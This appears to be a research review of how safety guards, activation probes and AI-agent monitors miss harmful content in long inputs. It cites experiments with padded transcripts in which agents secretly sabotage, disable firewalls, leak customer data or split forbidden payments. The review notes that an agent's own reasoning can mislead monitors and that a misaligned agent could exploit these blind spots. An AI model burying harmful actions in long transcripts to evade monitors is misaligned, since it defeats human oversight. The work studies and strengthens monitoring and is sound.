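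In *LongGuard*, researchers took inputs of 8,192 words or more and hid all the padding from the guards, leaving only the needle and the guard's instructions visible. Detection rose from 48% to 70%, so the padding was causing many of the misses. When they instead hid the needle and showed an equal amount of padding, the guards returned "unsafe" for 24% of the inputs. *LongGuard* takes this as evidence that detection rose because the needle was kept, not because the input was shorter. But a guard can't detect a passage hidden from it, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from shortening. Keeping the needle and hiding different amounts of padding would be a better test.

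The other intervention changed attention directly. The researchers first measured how selective each head was:

selectivity = (attention to needle / needle tokens) / (attention to padding / padding tokens)

If a 200-token needle gets 10% of a head's attention and 19,800 tokens of padding get 50%, the selectivity is about 20. The researchers picked the 5% of heads that ranked highest across all lengths. Most of these heads are a little past the middle of the model. Mostly the same heads attend to the needle in the general-purpose models the guards were built from, so guard training seems to strengthen existing heads more than it creates new ones.

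The researchers then multiplied these heads' attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed detection by at most 0.3 points. Attention to the needle in the selective heads therefore affects the verdict, and *LongGuard* bases one of its two repair methods on this effect.

The eightfold boost is larger than the average loss of attention, but it gains 6.4 points, less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the padding. Lost attention at the last token is therefore probably only part of the mechanism. Padding can also alter what the model computes at earlier tokens, before that information reaches the last token.

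### General explanations for failures on long inputs

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why language models do worse on long inputs in general. Each makes a different prediction about safety verdicts.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models often failed to use a document in the middle of a long input, with losses of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. If this holds for safety judges, they should miss an unsafe passage more often when it is in the middle, even if the input's length and the passage's share of it stay the same. *LongGuard* found that they do.

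Position has little effect on newer general-purpose models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied where the one document that answered a question appeared among 20. In English, the best and worst positions differed by an average of only 3.1 points across eight models, and reasoning before answering reduced the differences further. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports no position effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash for simple factual questions.

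Guards don't seem to have improved in the same way. Qwen3-8B varied by 3.5 points in the English test by Li and colleagues, but YuFeng-XGuard, which is built on the same model, had a 38-point gap between the ends and the middle. The inputs and scoring differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Nemotron Reasoning and GuardReasoner had two of the largest gaps even though they write out their reasoning. One likely reason for the difference is that in a question-answering test the question indicates what to look for, while a guard has to detect an unsafe passage without that help. Training may matter too. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same title as Liu and colleagues' study, traces the effect to the mix of tasks in training, some of which depend on early text and others on recent text. Guards are also trained mostly on short inputs, where little text is far from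 both the beginning and the end.

**Length alone.** Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between a problem and the question about it. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and even when the filler was hidden from the model, which lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to 67%. Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. If safety judges are affected in the same way, they will miss some unsafe passages even when the padding is blank and they can quote the passage.

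The 18-point loss with repeated needles fits this prediction, and several of the guards are built on Llama 3.1 8B. But Du and colleagues tested tasks that require calculation or reasoning, and a guard may need to do little more than find a plainly dangerous request to recognise it. Padding the SafetyNIAH needles with blank spaces would test the prediction directly.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed that models favour any token that has already appeared in the input. Putting the word "Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is in made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "Asia". Random words also became 10 to 100 times more likely as answers, though usually from a very low probability. Switching off a few per cent of the attention heads removed most of the effect, which is causal evidence that those heads produce it.

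Copying should affect a safety verdict mainly when the padding contains one of the label words, as an article about road safety might favour "safe". But a guard's instructions normally contain both labels already, and copying doesn't explain why the needle's share of the text should matter. Zhang and colleagues also argue that copying can't be the only cause of distraction, because their made-up words changed answers but had almost nothing in common with those answers. Larger models may not be safer in this respect, since *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that as models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, they became better at resisting false statements but more inclined to copy random words.

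### The same failure in activation probes

Some of the clearest evidence for dilution comes from activation probes, which are simpler classifiers than guard models. An activation probe is a small program that labels a prompt using the internal numbers a language model computes while processing it. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

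The basic probe gives every token a score and takes the average. If unsafe tokens score a, harmless tokens score b, and unsafe tokens make up a share s of the input, then

average score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With a = 10 and b = −1, an input containing a 200-token request scores 1.2 if the whole input is 1,000 tokens long and −0.89 if it is 20,000. If scores above zero mean "unsafe", the probe flags only the shorter input.

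The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The long prompts were mostly code, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The table compares several ways of combining the token scores, along with two Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
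|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The short and long attacks were different requests, but that can hardly explain a jump from 10% to 88%. Probes that used the highest scores were also trained only on short prompts, yet they caught nearly all the long attacks. The model's internal numbers therefore still contained clear signs of the attack, which averaging had diluted. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a guard that relies only on the internal numbers at the last token.

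Using the highest score raises more false alarms on longer inputs, because harmless text has more chances to score high by accident. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the false alarm rate would be 1% at 1,000 tokens and 18% at 20,000. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention-weighted averaging and then switched it to the highest scores. After the switch, it missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts.

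## Do monitors miss more when an agent's transcript is long?

The guard models in the SafetyNIAH tests were mostly small and had been trained mostly on short text. Monitors are often leading general-purpose models that accept up to a million tokens, so they might handle long transcripts better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when Kramár and colleagues had it judge prompts of nearly a million tokens, but the attacks in those prompts were user requests. A monitor has to notice something an agent did, perhaps in a single command, during hours of ordinary work.

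In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested three leading models as monitors. All three missed more harmful actions when the transcript was long. "Context rot" is the decline in a model's performance as its input grows.

### How long transcripts get

Coding agents produce very long transcripts because every file they open and every test they run adds text. According to Martin and Roger, the transcripts that monitors must classify often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000. A harmful command of 200 tokens makes up 0.2% of a 100,000-token transcript and 0.04% of a 500,000-token one.

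Some published figures are higher still, but they may be running totals rather than transcript lengths. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model on SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks. An agent normally rereads its whole transcript at every turn, so a running total counts the same text repeatedly. If the 8 million is such a total, the average input was about 52,000 tokens per turn, and a transcript that grew steadily would end at about 104,000 tokens.

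Many agents also shorten their own context by replacing older material with a summary when they approach their token limit or after a fixed number of turns. The operator must then decide whether the monitor reads the full record or the shortened version. The full record is longer, but the summary may leave out the harmful action.

### Two sets of long transcripts

Martin and Roger built two kinds of test. For the first, they took a clean transcript of one author's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful command to one of the agent's ordinary commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a program. The attacks were obvious, so the monitor only had to notice them.

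The second test used transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitors, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. This harm is subtler than in the first test. The researchers added harmless Claude Code transcripts either before the harmful part or on both sides of it. Both tests let them compare how often a monitor caught the same kind of harm in short and long transcripts.

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning. Their prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to monitor its staff's AI agents. It began with a list of harmful behaviours, such as sabotage, deception and weakening security, which the monitor had to look for in the transcript. It ended, after the transcript, with advice about legitimate activities that the monitor shouldn't flag and an instruction to begin the answer with "true" or "false". With instructions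 at both ends of the input, the monitor didn't have to rely on a task description hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. Without such a limit, a monitor could catch every attack by flagging every transcript.

### More misses after 800,000 harmless tokens

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the MonitorBench transcripts, the three monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

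The obvious attacks also became much harder to detect, and no monitor caught all of them in the long transcripts. But the monitors could identify the same commands when the researchers cut the transcript off right after them. The monitors could evidently recognize such commands as harmful, but had difficulty picking them out from everything else in a long transcript.

A misaligned agent could exploit this weakness deliberately, which makes it a security problem as well as a source of accidental misses.

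#### What a multiple of the miss rate means

A monitor that misses thirty times as often after padding may still be good or may be useless, depending on its miss rate before padding. The table shows the miss rate after padding for two starting rates.

| Miss rate in the original transcripts | Twice as high | 10 times as high | 30 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | impossible |

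Out of 1,000 harmful transcripts, the first monitor misses 10 at the original length and 300 when the transcripts are longer, a thirtyfold increase. The second misses 100 at the original length and 200 when they are longer, a twofold increase. Since a miss rate can't exceed 100%, the most it can multiply by is 1 divided by the starting rate. A monitor whose misses rise thirtyfold must therefore have started with a miss rate of 3.3% or less.

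The monitors that did best on short transcripts therefore tend to have the largest multiples. A monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% has a multiple of 30, but it still catches more than one whose miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, a multiple of 5. Multiples are also unstable when the starting rate is low. If a monitor misses 1 of 100 short transcripts and 30 of 100 long ones, one more miss among the short transcripts would cut the multiple from 30 to 15.

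To know how many harmful transcripts will get past a monitor, operators need its miss rate at the transcript lengths their agents produce.

### Harmless text before and after the harmful part

Martin and Roger moved the obvious attacks through the long transcripts and found that detection was lowest in the middle, especially for the monitor without reasoning. In the subtler test, adding 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it reduced that monitor's detection rate to 5%. Opus 4.6 did much better with reasoning on, but it also caught fewer attacks than it did without the added work.

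In that case the monitor missed the harmful part 95% of the time even though it came about five sixths of the way through the transcript, so "the middle" covers more than the exact centre.

Anthropic published exact rates from a similar test in its April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was then using on its internal traffic. The test used two sets of transcripts. One, MonitorBench Hard, had 20 transcripts, and the monitor judged each three times. The other was an internal set that included transcripts from a red-teaming exercise, real transcripts of reckless behaviour, and synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour.

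| Test set | Harmless tokens before | Harmless tokens after | Detection without reasoning | Detection with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitorBench Hard | 0 | 0 | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 200,000 | 0 | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 200,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 32% |
| Internal set | 200,000 | 0 | 81% | 87% |
| Internal set | 400,000 | 0 | 77% | 87% |

Each percentage for MonitorBench Hard comes from 60 verdicts. Without reasoning, the monitor missed 6 of 60 with no padding, 19 with padding before the harmful part, and 57 with padding on both sides. Compared with no padding, the miss rate was 3.2 times as high with padding before the harmful part and 9.5 times as high with padding on both sides. The second increase is close to the maximum, because a 10% miss rate can grow at most tenfold.

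With only 20 different transcripts, the rates are imprecise. At 68%, the margin of error is between 12 and 20 percentage points, depending on how similar the three verdicts on each transcript are. The gap between 68% without reasoning and 63% with it is only three verdicts and could easily be due to chance. The drop from 90% to 5% is far too large for chance to explain.

Harmless text after the harmful part seems to lower detection more than harmless text before it. On MonitorBench Hard, adding 200,000 tokens before the harmful part lowered detection by 22 points for the monitor without reasoning, and adding another 200,000 after it lowered detection by a further 63 points. The input with padding on both sides was also the longest, but results on the internal set make total length a less likely explanation. There, doubling the harmless text before the harmful part from 200,000 to 400,000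 tokens lowered detection by only 4 points without reasoning and not at all with it.

However, the two sets differ in difficulty, and length may matter more for subtle harm than for blatant harm. To separate the effect of length from that of position, Anthropic could run MonitorBench Hard with 400,000 tokens before the harmful part and none after, and then with all 400,000 after. If detection stayed near 68% in the first case and fell sharply in the second, the text after the harmful part would be causing the drop.

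The internal set also shows that length doesn't always cause large losses. The table has no unpadded catch rate for the whole set, but Anthropic gives rates for three groups of transcripts within it: 80%, 86% and 92% for the monitor without reasoning. If the rate for the whole set falls in that range, adding 400,000 harmless tokens lowered it by 3 to 15 points. Half as much text lowered the monitor's catch rate on MonitorBench Hard by much more.

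Anthropic considers padding on both sides less like its actual practice, because it runs the monitor many times as a transcript grows. When the monitor runs soon after a harmful action, the action is near the end of the transcript, where detection is better. The 5% rate applies to a monitor that reads the transcript only once, long after the action, so it may be the more relevant figure for an operator who checks only finished transcripts.

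#### Why position matters here

These results suggest that training on short inputs is not the only reason position affects guard models more than general-purpose models that answer questions. The monitors were general-purpose models, and they also handled the middle of transcripts poorly.

That favours the other explanation, that a safety judge has no question specifying what to look for. A monitor's prompt lists broad kinds of harm, and almost any command in a coding transcript could belong to one of them. The evidence is indirect, because the monitors' inputs were also far longer than those in the question-answering tests. Researchers could test the explanation by asking a monitor about one particular action, such as disabling a firewall, and checking whether it still misses more when the action is in the middle of the transcript.

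The results are consistent with Gemini 2.5 Flash's low miss rate on very long prompts, because Kramár and colleagues never put the harmful request in the middle of a long run of agent actions.

### When only some monitors get worse

Average results can hide large differences between monitors, as Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap*. That study used agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns and a different kind of harm.

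Xu's monitors checked a service that several customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states it. The detail is the user's own in a clean run and another customer's in a leak. Both values are picked at random from the same small pool, and nothing in the transcript shows whose detail the assistant gave.

Monitors can't solve this task from one transcript, and Xu proves it. The score is balanced accuracy, which in the terms used here is

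balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that sees one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how different leaky and clean transcripts are. It is 1 if no transcript could come from both kinds of run and 0 if every transcript is equally likely under both. In Xu's design it is 0, so even a perfect monitor can only reach 50%.

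Average accuracy on single transcripts stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Accuracy was already near chance on short transcripts, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that the monitors can handle long ones.

The informative test gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed. If the assistant states a different value in the second run, its first answer depended on data it should not have used. The monitors also received an explicit rule to compare the two stated values and block the answer if they differed. With the second run and the rule, seven monitors averaged 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions.

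From 2 to 64 turns, the two weak monitors, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or gained up to 9. The modest average decline therefore describes none of the seven. If the two weak monitors had each lost 39 points and the others had not changed, the average loss would be 11 points, even though five monitors had lost nothing.

The two monitors that failed were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on the longest. Xu found nothing in their short-session scores that predicted this. Model size doesn't explain the failures either, since Llama 3.3 70B was among the five that held up and is almost as large as Qwen 2.5 72B, which failed. An operator would have to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will monitor in use.

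The explicit rule may also reduce the effect of length. When the monitors had both runs but no rule, their average fell from 65.8% on single-turn sessions to 55.9% at 16 turns, a loss of about 10 points, compared with 4 when they had the rule. This fits the idea that monitors handle long inputs better when told exactly what to look for, but here too the average may hide differences between monitors.

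Xu's numbers aren't comparable with those of Martin and Roger. Xu's models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 64 turns is less than half the length of an average SWE-rebench session. Balanced accuracy also combines misses and false alarms, so a loss of 39 points could come from either. A monitor that blocked every long session would have no misses but would score only 50%.

The study takes unusual care to keep its padding harmless. Xu chose the surrounding turns independently of whether a leak had occurred and placed the requested detail in the middle. An automatic check then found two filler lines that happened to contain one of the possible values. A monitor could have mistaken such a line for evidence, and a researcher skimming the text might have missed it.

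### Artificial transcripts and natural ones

Adding harmless work to a harmful transcript makes it longer without changing the harm, but the combined transcript may look unnatural. For example, the agent might finish a task for one programmer, then disable a firewall on another system, and perhaps return to programming. In a real session, earlier events lead up to the harmful action, and the user's earlier instructions help determine whether the action was allowed.

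This could bias the results in either direction. An abrupt change of task might draw the monitor's attention to the harmful part and make detection too easy. But after 500,000 tokens of innocent work, a monitor might mistake an unrelated fragment at the end for a test file or a copied log. The kind of padding may also matter. In *LongGuard*, guards caught far more unsafe passages in program code than in chatbot conversations. Martin and Roger's harmless text was all coding work, so monitors of agents that handle email or payments could do better or worse.

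Natural long transcripts avoid the splices but have another problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) evaluates six judges, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on long records of agents at work. The judges looked for failed tasks, not harmful behaviour. In one test they had to decide whether a run had failed, and in another they had to find the step where the failure began.

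Finding the step became harder as the runs grew longer. On software engineering tasks, two large open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the right step only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, and length did not predict how well the judges did at this. Their F1 score was about 88% on computer tasks from TerminalBench and about 70% on software engineering tasks, although the runs were equally long.

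That comparison shows that the type of task matters a great deal. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the two sets were equally long and differed in other ways. A failed task may also leave traces throughout the rest of the run, such as error messages and failed tests, while a harmful command can succeed without leaving any. Showing a monitor the same harmful action in transcripts of different lengths, as Martin and Roger did, gives better evidence about length.

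A cleaner design would start with one long, natural session that contains a harmful action and cut harmless stretches that no later step depends on. The short and long versions would then share the same task, user and harmful action, and neither would contain text added from elsewhere. This would take much more work than joining files, since someone would have to check that every shortened version still made sense.

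### Lost ability or a stricter standard?

Martin and Roger kept false alarms below 2% but didn't measure them precisely, so they trust comparisons of one monitor at different lengths more than comparisons between monitors. A monitor that flags 1.9% of clean transcripts and one that flags 0.1% both meet the limit, but the first will usually catch more attacks simply because it flags more readily.

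The same problem can affect a single monitor if long inputs change how readily it flags anything. Suppose a monitor gives each transcript an internal suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts with a 2% false alarm rate, raising the threshold until it catches only 68% would lower the false alarm rate to 0.2%. The monitor would miss more than three times as many attacks, even though it could still tell harmful from harmless transcripts as well as before.

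If a monitor's bar for flagging transcripts is too high, an operator can correct it by changing the prompt or the threshold. But when the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts have moved closer together, catching the missed attacks will produce more false alarms.

A false alarm limit of 2% can't separate these cases. A monitor that flags none of 150 clean transcripts probably has a false alarm rate below 2%, but researchers would need many more transcripts to distinguish 0.2% from 1%. They could learn more from fewer transcripts by asking monitors for a score instead of "true" or "false". In at least one experiment, the scores suggest lost ability. Yang and colleagues found that monitors rated harmless transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens as more suspicious than harmful ones.

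### Harm spread over many steps

All of Martin and Roger's attacks occupied a short section of the transcript. They expect that harm spread over many steps could be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

For example, an agent might turn off a backup that is slowing down a test, then 300,000 tokens later delete some files that it believes are backed up. Each step might be reasonable alone, but together they cause harm. A monitor has to notice both steps and connect them. If it had an independent 60% chance of noticing each step, it would notice both only 36% of the time, and it could still fail to connect them.

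Length and harmfulness are also harder to separate in such cases. The mistake is only natural if there is some distance between the backup and the deletion, so researchers can't create a short version just by removing the padding. They would have to vary the total length and the distance between the two steps one at a time.

### Newer monitors

The exact rates by length in Anthropic's test apply to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced for part of its monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, by August 2026 the company was using Opus 4.8 for the monitor that reads both an agent's input and its output, and still using Opus 4.6 for a second monitor that reads only the output. The length of the earlier transcript matters much less for the second monitor, which never sees that text but also lacks the history that might explain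 an action.

A newer model could detect more harm in short transcripts, but its detection rate could still fall just as much when transcripts get long. Xu's two failing monitors show that good results on short sessions don't establish how a monitor will do on long ones. Anthropic's padded MonitorBench test needs only 60 verdicts for each arrangement of harmless text, so it would be easy to repeat whenever the monitor changes. A larger set of harmful transcripts would make the results more precise.

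## Can harmless activity make an innocent agent look suspicious?

Because Martin and Roger kept false alarms below 2%, their experiments could reveal missed attacks but not a large rise in false alarms. False alarms matter because a person has to check every transcript that a monitor flags. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang and colleagues compared harmful and innocent transcripts of increasing length. They report that in long transcripts, monitors rated innocent agents at least as suspicious as harmful ones.

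### The bank-transfer experiment

The agent's task was to read a user's emails, work out how much money she owed each of her friends, and make the payments. The task comes from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents also have a secret harmful side task. The monitors saw the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning or any secret instructions. They scored each transcript from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

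The harmful transcripts contained one of four violations:

- **Lookalike address:** the agent pays an account whose address is almost identical to the right one.
- **Wrong person:** the user asks the agent to pay whoever holds a certain role, and it pays someone else.
- **Split payment:** the agent divides one forbidden payment into several smaller ones.
- **Broken limit:** the agent ignores a restriction on what it may spend the money on.

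SHADE-Arena transcripts are typically 20,000 or 30,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues added harmless email and file searches to produce transcripts in six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position.

Each harmful transcript had an innocent counterpart. For the wrong-person and broken-limit violations, the researchers restored the correct detail and changed nothing else. For the other two violations, they removed the harmful steps, so the innocent version contained slightly less activity. Human reviewers checked a sample of the transcripts and confirmed that the added searches hadn't changed which ones were safe.

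Seven Claude models served as monitors, ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5.

### The suspicion gap

The main measure is

suspicion gap = (mean score of harmful transcripts) − (mean score of innocent transcripts)

A large gap between the two groups' scores means the monitor tells them apart, and a gap near zero means it doesn't. But the gap alone can't show which group's scores have moved. In the constructed example below, every transcript in a group gets the same score, and the operator sends anything that scores 3 or more to a human reviewer.

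| Case | Harmful | Innocent | Gap | Sent to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Harmful ones only |
| Long transcripts, innocent scores rise | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | Everything |
| Long transcripts, harmful scores fall | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Long transcripts, all scores rise | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Everything |

The gap shrinks to 0.1 whether innocent transcripts score higher or harmful ones score lower. These create opposite problems for the operator, because the reviewer receives every transcript in the first case and none in the second.

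A more common measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. AUC therefore depends only on how the monitor ranks the transcripts. It is 1 in all four cases because every harmful transcript still scores higher than every innocent one. An operator who noticed the change could fix the monitor by moving the threshold, for example to 3.45 when only the innocent scores have risen.

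Yang and colleagues prefer the gap because AUC can stay the same despite such shifts, but so can the gap. When all scores rise by 1.5 points, the gap stays at 2.0 even though the reviewer now receives every innocent transcript. To tell whether a monitor scores innocent transcripts too high, an operator needs their mean score or the false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

### Results in long transcripts

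With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap narrowed as the transcripts grew and was about zero above 50,000 tokens. The drop was sharpest for lookalike addresses and split payments.

For the wrong-person and broken-limit violations, the monitor separated harmful from innocent transcripts poorly at every length, so length can't be the main problem. The harmful and innocent transcripts in each pair differ in only one detail, which makes them harder to tell apart. The monitor was also asked about suspicious behaviour, and a payment to the wrong person can look like an honest mistake.

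Yang and colleagues also report that above 30,000 tokens, innocent transcripts scored higher than harmful ones. If so, moving the threshold wouldn't be enough to fix the monitor, because its ranking would be no better than chance or even partly reversed. But with so few transcripts, a small reversal is hard to establish, although a large drop in the gap between the two groups' average scores would be clear. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, the gap between 20 harmful and 20 innocent transcripts has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, or 0.4 if we combine the three positions.

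According to the researchers, a monitor that loses track of a long transcript defaults to high suspicion or refuses to answer. To prevent this, they designed a two-stage "ledger" method in which one model extracts the relevant facts and another scores them.

#### Refusals and unreadable answers

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to score 100% of the split-payment transcripts up to 40,000 tokens long, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000, and 87% of those above that. Yang and colleagues believe the model mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Long transcripts didn't cause the refusals, since the refusal rate was lower above 40,000 tokens.

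The way researchers count refusals and unreadable answers can make a judge look more prone to false alarms, or more erratic, than it is. In *LongGuard*, for example, unreadable verdicts made some guards seem to raise more false alarms on long inputs. Weng and colleagues had the same problem when they reworded their safety policy. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% without those cases and 26.6% if each one counted as a flip. Reporting refusals and unreadable answers separately avoids the problem.

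### Were the added searches really harmless?

The monitor's prompt contained conflicting instructions about searches. It stated that looking at available information is never suspicious, even if the information seems irrelevant. But the scorecard in the same prompt assigned a 3 to gathering information "beyond immediate task needs" and a 4 to gathering it with no apparent purpose for the task.

The padding consisted of searches that the task didn't need, so a monitor that followed the scorecard could correctly give a padded innocent transcript a 3 or a 4. Some of what Yang and colleagues call paranoia may therefore just be the result of following the scorecard. The searches also don't fully count as harmless context, because under that scorecard they are evidence about the correct score. Scoring the same transcripts again without the two lines in the scorecard would show how much those lines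 affect the scores.

The padding also changed which tools the agent used. The table shows how much of each transcript was added text and how much the mix of tools differed from the original (0 means no change).

| Violation | Added text, 20,000–30,000 tokens | Added text, 30,000–40,000 | Added text, over 50,000 | Tool change, 20,000–30,000 | Tool change, 30,000–40,000 | Tool change, over 50,000 |
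|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike address | 10% | 47% | 58% | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Wrong person | 2% | 47% | 53% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Split payment | 8% | 9% | 6% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Broken limit | 36% | 48% | 53% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |

For lookalike addresses and wrong-person payments, the mix of tools changed abruptly at about 30,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues report that innocent transcripts scored higher above that same length. The monitors may have been reacting to an agent that spent much of its time searching, rather than to length itself.

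Split payments are the exception, because the gap collapsed even though the mix of tools hardly changed. A change of tools therefore can't be the whole explanation. Added searches probably didn't cause the collapse either, since they made up only 6% of the longest split-payment transcripts. The paper doesn't explain what else made those transcripts long.

These results all come from one kind of task and one company's models. Yang and colleagues do not report repeated runs on identical transcripts, so the noise in the scores is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that these monitors lost the ability to tell harmful transcripts from innocent ones, but weaker evidence that harmless activity was the cause.

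### False alarms in short transcripts

Careful work can look suspicious even when the transcript is short. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested monitors on agents doing desktop, financial and clinical tasks. The runs averaged 7.9 steps, and 80 of them were innocent. One monitor, adapted from MAS-Shield, a defence for groups of cooperating agents, flagged 96.6% of the innocent runs. It often treated careful, harmless checking as a reason to intervene.

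Part of the difficulty is that some of the harmful runs in this test looked much like those of an innocent agent verifying its work. In these harmful runs, the agent kept rereading documents and cross-checking facts without making real progress, or carried on after it had finished the task.

The researchers' own monitor uses the user's request to work out what the agent may do, what it should achieve and what evidence it may use, then compares each of the agent's steps with that description. With the two larger of the three models they tested, the monitor left at least 95.8% of innocent runs unflagged on every benchmark. MAS-Shield was built for a different job, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. However, the runs were too short for their length to explain its false alarms.

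Xu found that false alarms also depend on what the monitor treats as evidence. In the tests for leaked customer data, monitors that compared only the requested detail across two runs flagged 0.9% of clean cases. When told to block on any difference, they flagged 75.7%, because a chatbot often words the same answer differently. But the strict rule also caught 90.4% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply, while the narrow comparison caught 1.4%.

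### Monitors that do better with less

Instead of adding harmless text, researchers can also give a monitor less to read. The 2026 paper *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* did this in three environments:

- **SHADE-Arena**, where the agent works as a personal assistant and produces long transcripts.
- **MLE-Sabotage**, where it does machine-learning engineering.
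- **BigCodeBench-Sabotage**, where it solves a programming problem in a single step.

In the harmful runs, the agent had a secret side task as well as its main task. Some monitors saw only the agent's actions, some only its written reasoning, and some both. The researchers also tested a method they call extract-and-evaluate, in which one monitor reads everything and picks out relevant excerpts. A second monitor then scores the excerpts, with only a description of the main task for context.

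Extract-and-evaluate worked best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor and environment. Showing the monitor all the reasoning and actions worked best only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SHADE-Arena. The researchers call this the "less-is-more effect". But monitors that saw only the actions, with none of the reasoning, did worst in five of the eight combinations.

Extract-and-evaluate made its largest gain in BigCodeBench-Sabotage with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method, and 19.9 points more when the sabotage was subtle. When the larger GPT-4.1 scored the excerpts that GPT-4.1-mini had picked, the gain rose to 31.5 points. That figure overstates the benefit of filtering, because the competing methods used only the smaller model. Smaller monitors gained more from filtering than larger ones.

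#### Why the extra text was not irrelevant

The researchers read transcripts to find out why more information could make monitors less accurate. The agents were often open about the sabotage in their reasoning and sometimes quoted their secret instructions. This misled monitors into believing that the user had asked for the side task, even though the monitors also had the user's real instructions. A monitor that saw only excerpts read less of the agent's justification and was usually better at noticing that the side task didn't match those instructions.

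The text that extract-and-evaluate removed was therefore relevant to the verdict. It contained evidence about what the agent was doing, along with misleading reasons to consider it acceptable. The study shows that an agent's own explanations can lead monitors away from a correct verdict, but it provides little evidence about the effect of neutral text.

Filtering can also remove relevant evidence. In SHADE-Arena, the extracting monitor fairly often classified the side task as innocent and left out the most suspicious passages. This may be why full access worked best there for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

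#### Long reasoning and fixed false alarm rates

In one comparison, the researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent with and without extended reasoning. Its transcripts were about ten times as long with extended reasoning. Monitors that read only the agent's reasoning caught 61.7% of its subtle sabotage when extended reasoning was off and 20.0% when it was on.

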